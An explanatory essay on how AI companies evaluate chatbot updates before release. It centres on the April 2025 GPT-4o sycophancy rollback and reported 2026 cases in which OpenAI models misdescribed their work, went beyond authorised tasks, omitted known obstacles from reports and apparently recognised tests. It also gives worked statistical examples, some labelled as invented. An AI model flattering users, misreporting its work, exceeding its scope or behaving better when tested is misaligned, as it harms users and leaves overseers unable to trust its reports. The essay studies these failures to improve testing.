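Outcome tests also take time. METR reported on its second trial six months after starting it, by which point developers were using newer tools. A study by He and colleagues estimates that output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and had roughly doubled after nine months, so a company that stopped measuring after four weeks would have missed most of the gain. A short test can also make a new model look better than it is, if users are excited about it for the first month and its mistakes surface later.

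A company that can't wait has to pick an early outcome and hope it predicts the later one. For the tenant, that could be whether he bought a certified filter within a month. The company can check the link by testing the water in a few hundred homes. If half the tenants who buy filters never install them, purchases are a poor guide to safe water.

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on AI coding assistants, counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study uses about five. Positive effects were more common in developers' perceptions than in objective measurements. Having so many measures to choose from also makes chance findings likely. If a company tests five independent outcomes at the 5% level and the new model changes none of them, it still has a 23% chance of finding at least one significant difference. It should therefore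 name its main outcome before it sees the data.

Speed is a popular measure of usefulness, but a person can do something quickly that wasn't worth doing. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected both their speed and the value of their work. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of her data. The display would have taken far longer to build without AI, so the time saved is large, but she wouldn't have built it without AI because it matters little to the project.

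Even the lower figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between felt and measured speed in the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic or overcorrected. METR recommends also asking managers, who may judge the work's value more objectively.

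The company also has to decide whether to train on the outcome it measures. A model trained to increase filter purchases could learn to recommend filters to people whose pipes contain no lead. Purchases would then go up without making anyone's water safer. The company could notice this by continuing to test the water in some homes, as long as it keeps those results out of training.

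## Deciding on a release when scores and testers disagree

Outcome tests can take months, and a company usually has to decide on a release before the results come in. When it decides, it has test scores, votes from a small group of users, and the opinions of in-house testers. In April 2025, the scores and votes for an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o looked good, but some testers thought something was wrong. OpenAI released the update anyway and withdrew it within days.

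### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had made five major updates to the model in a year. For each update, it tested many small training changes separately, combined them into one model, and reviewed that model for release.

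The April update combined changes to how the model used fresh data, users' feedback and ChatGPT's memory of its users. One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI added it to existing rewards for qualities such as correctness and safety. The new reward was appealing because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The review began with offline evaluations, in which the model answers fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths and coding. In-house experts also talked to the model, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for made-up facts and deception mainly to track progress, and rarely to decide whether to ship a model. Finally, it ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down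 ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how they use ChatGPT.

The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the experts worried about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while, but its release review didn't test for it. OpenAI decided that users' positive response outweighed the experts' unease.

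The A/B test was a poor check on this particular update, because thumbs-ups were now part of both the training and the test.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it knew the model was behaving badly. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, repeats a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs when asked by someone posing as a person with an eating disorder. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gets before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

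### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI first attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback, in a short post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin". He much preferred the longer one that followed on 2 May, which reminded him of the reports engineers write after a service goes down.

The longer post is also more cautious about the cause. OpenAI knows what it changed in training, what its tests showed and what its experts told it, but it calls its explanation of the cause an "early assessment". It believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably made this worse. It had seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that this happens broadly.

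Changes to the rewards that look fine separately could cause trouble together. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.5 points less than a frank one under the old rewards, and each of three changes raises its score by 0.2 relative to the frank reply. The flattering reply is still 0.3 points behind with any one change and 0.1 behind with any two. With all three, it is 0.1 ahead, and training starts to favour flattery. A company that tested the changes one at a time could miss this.

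To find out which changes caused the sycophancy, OpenAI could have trained a model for each of the eight combinations of the three changes and tested them all for sycophancy in the same way. It could also have run a smaller experiment, repeating the full update without the thumbs reward. If the sycophancy had disappeared, the thumbs reward would have been necessary for it, though perhaps only in combination with the other changes. Neither post reports such an experiment. The episode is therefore good evidence that offline scores and users' votes can favour a sycophantic model, but weaker evidence that training on thumbs-ups produced one.

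### What the testers had noticed

OpenAI concluded that its experts had sensed a blind spot in its other tests. They had noticed a change in the model's manner that no metric covered, but they hadn't said what harm it would do. Their description, "slightly off," would have seemed just as perceptive if the update had turned out to be too cold or too long-winded.

A single correct hunch is also weak evidence that hunches are reliable. If testers feel uneasy about half of all updates for no good reason, half of the bad updates will come with a warning by pure luck. To judge the testers, a company needs a record of every update, with their opinion from before the release and any serious fault that appeared later. The record has to include warnings that came to nothing and faults that no tester sensed. An invented record of 20 updates might look like this:

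| | Serious fault appeared | No serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| Testers objected | 3 | 4 |
| Testers did not object | 1 | 12 |

Serious faults followed three of the seven updates that testers objected to (43%) but only one of the 13 they accepted (8%). The company should take such objections seriously, even though most are wrong. But if objections were unrelated to faults, a record at least this favourable to the testers would still occur about 10% of the time, and at five major updates a year, it would take four years to collect results for all 20.

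The record will also have gaps if the company always does what its testers say. Nobody will learn whether a blocked update would have caused harm, so the top row of the table will stay empty.

Testers can solve much of this problem by making specific predictions. A tester who feels uneasy about an update could write, "This version agrees with false claims more often than the last one." The company can test that in a day or two, whether or not it releases the update. If ten testers each make two predictions per update, and there are five updates a year, the company will have 100 predictions to check after a year and can see which testers are usually right.

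After the rollback, OpenAI changed its release rules so that problems with personality, reliability, deception or made-up facts can block a release. The company committed to blocking a release when indirect measurements or testers' impressions point to a problem, even if A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the review, give more weight to hands-on testing, and explain the known limitations of even small updates. In some cases, users will be able to volunteer to try a model before its release.

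These rules close the gap that let the April update through, but they don't specify how many testers have to object or how strongly. A manager with a good A/B result could still decide that a few vague complaints aren't enough to block a release. The volunteers may not help much in catching sycophancy either, since people who sign up to try new versions of ChatGPT probably like it more than most users do.

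### Respecting what users prefer, or overruling it

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected so strongly that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Users objected again when OpenAI withdrew it in 2026. They preferred a model that the company had decided to retire, but they weren't defending its April update, which OpenAI had reversed long before either protest.

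Unlike paid raters, many of the model's users had acted on its advice over several months and seen the results, so their opinion deserves some weight. The experts who test OpenAI's models are experienced designers who have absorbed its Model Spec, a document on how the models should behave. If these experts can veto whatever feels wrong to them, their taste replaces that of hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI isn't a neutral judge either, because it has its own reasons to retire a model, including the cost of running it.

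A company can sometimes avoid the choice by offering more than one version. In its first post, OpenAI conceded that a single default personality can't suit everyone and promised users a choice of several. In the OpenAI forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user wanted a list of changes before each update and a way to postpone or decline it. Either approach would let people keep a personality they like without imposing it on everyone else.

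The case for overruling users is strongest when their preference depends on a false belief. Suppose someone shows a chatbot his plan for a restaurant and enjoys hearing that it is excellent. He would probably stop valuing the praise if he learned that the chatbot praises nearly every plan. But someone who likes a cheerful greeting wouldn't mind learning that everyone gets the same one. A company could test whether a preference depends on a false belief by telling a random half of its users how often each version of the chatbot praises weak plans, then asking all of them which version they prefer. If 60% of the uninformed users choose the flattering version but only 40% of the informed ones do, its popularity depends largely on users not knowing how often it praises weak plans.

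A release decision should override some user preferences even when users know how the model behaves. Someone with an eating disorder may understand that the chatbot will praise hunger on request, and want it for that reason. The harm can also fall on others, as when a model encourages an angry person to act on a grievance. OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it hadn't paid enough attention to this.

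The protests also don't show how many users preferred GPT-4o, because people who are content with a change rarely write in. A company could find out by offering both models to a random sample of users for a month and asking them to choose. It would then have to check whether the people who chose GPT-4o liked its warmth or its willingness to agree with them. The company can safely leave warmth to users' taste, but willingness to agree may be popular and still do harm.

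### One release, step by step

A hypothetical company is deciding whether to release a new version of its chatbot. Before testing it, the company writes down which results will block the release, so that nobody can explain away a bad result later. Either a clear fall in task success or a rise of more than two percentage points in factual errors will block it. The company also agrees to test for any specific fault that several testers report, and to set the limit for each of these tests before running it.

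Twelve testers then spend a day with the new version. They write down their objections before they see any scores or one another's notes, because a tester who knows that users love the model may keep a vague doubt to herself. Three of them complain that the model gave a correct answer but backed down when they disagreed.

The company looks at the scores only now. Users preferred the new version in 54% of 2,000 comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 56%, so the preference is real. Factual errors haven't risen. Each version succeeded on 62% of 1,500 tasks, though the true success rates could differ by about 3.5 points in either direction. A manager could reasonably argue that users like the new version and that it does their tasks just as well, but users may like it because it gives in to them.

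The three complaints could be a coincidence. If each tester has a 5% chance of making this complaint about an ordinary release, at least three of the 12 will make it only about 2% of the time. But the company would have noticed three similar complaints about anything. If there are 20 equally common kinds of complaint, three or more testers will share at least one of them in about a third of ordinary releases. Three matching complaints are therefore not enough reason to block a release, but they are enough to justify testing for the problem.

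The company can start by splitting the votes from its 2,000 existing comparisons according to whether the user had stated an opinion in the conversation.

| Conversations | Comparisons | New version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| User stated an opinion | 500 | 64% |
| User stated no opinion | 1,500 | 50.7% |
| All | 2,000 | 54% |

Nearly all of the new version's lead comes from conversations where users expressed an opinion for it to agree with. This fits the testers' complaint but doesn't prove it, since the users may have been right and the new version may have been better at recognising that.

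Next, the company tests the complaint directly. It takes 400 questions that both versions answer correctly and has a scripted user reply, "I don't think that's right," without giving a reason. It decides beforehand to block the release if the share of abandoned answers rises by more than three percentage points. The old version abandons 12% of its correct answers and the new one 21%. The nine-point difference has a confidence interval from about four to 14, so even the low end exceeds the limit.

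A model that gives in more easily might also correct more of its mistakes. The company repeats the test on 400 questions that both versions get wrong, and finds that the new version corrects 43% of its answers after the user objects, compared with 40% for the old one. That difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, the new version abandons nine more correct answers than the old one for every 100 that users challenge, and corrects only three more for every 100 wrong answers challenged. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the new version does more harm than good whenever the model was right in over a quarter of the disputes.

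The company blocks the release and revises the training. If the next version stops giving in but users now prefer it only 51% of the time, the company may have little worth releasing.

The company would have needed more than 400 questions to be confident that the complaint was unfounded. If the two versions' true rates are the same, it takes about 1,800 questions per version to have an 80% chance of ruling out a three-point rise. If the complaint had turned out to be unfounded, the company could have released the new version in stages. It would first give the new version to a random 1% of users and have people check a sample of conversations in which a user disputed an answer. It could then expand to 10% and later to nearly everyone, keeping a small random group on the old version for three months to compare outcomes.

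In April 2025, 1% of ChatGPT's users would have been about five million people a week, enough to expose a common fault while sparing the other 99%. But the company has to wait long enough at each stage to learn something. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced model at the time, in September 2026, a limited group of organisations got it first and paying ChatGPT users followed within days, according to The Next Web (2026). A few days is long enough to notice that a model flatters everyone, but not to find out whether people who took its advice regretted it a month later. The organisations that got it first may not ask for that kind of advice at all.

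Whatever the company decides, it adds the result to its record of testers' predictions. In this case, three testers noticed a real fault and nine missed it.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had shown more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and it tended to go beyond the task users had authorised without checking with them. It did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, but the original Wall Street Journal report didn't name the evaluations.

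The new model had also improved. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* mentions less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before finishing a task. The two changes may be connected, since a model that pushes harder to finish a job has more chances to do something it shouldn't. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep a model within its permitted limits while letting it push through obstacles.

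This decision was easier in one way than the one about GPT-4o. OpenAI had tests that covered the problem, so nobody had to weigh a vague feeling against good numbers. The press reports credit internal tests, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says OpenAI's safety team identified the faults. None of the reports mentions paid raters. Raters may have helped build or grade the tests, but these reports give no evidence that their ratings revealed the problem.

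Ordinary ratings have trouble revealing false reports of completed work. A rater can see flattery in a reply, but she can't tell from a model's report alone whether the model did the work described. If one report mentions a skipped step and another falsely describes the work as finished, she may well prefer the second. To catch the false claim, she needs a log of the model's actions and time to read it.

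The decision also depends on what a company compares the new model with. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so GPT-6.1 Astra had a strong predecessor to match. In October, OpenAI released a cheaper model from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Terra. It was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about what had blocked it, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). Because that comparison is with an older generation, it doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Terra would have passed the test that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

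OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1. It had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model communicated with users about its work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Yet GPT-6.2 has a similar weakness, according to OpenAI's safety overview, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

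GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, and OpenAI may have judged the remaining fault small enough to accept. But a rule that no model may report its work less honestly than its predecessor would have blocked the release. A company that allows small declines should also compare each model with a fixed standard. If it permits a decline of three points per release, four releases can lower the score by 12 points without breaking the rule.

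GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising that it was being tested. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use. thezvi argues that similar scores may therefore hide a decline. OpenAI could check by comparing the model's reports with its logs on a random sample of real tasks after the release, and counting how often the reports left out an obstacle that the logs show it had detected.
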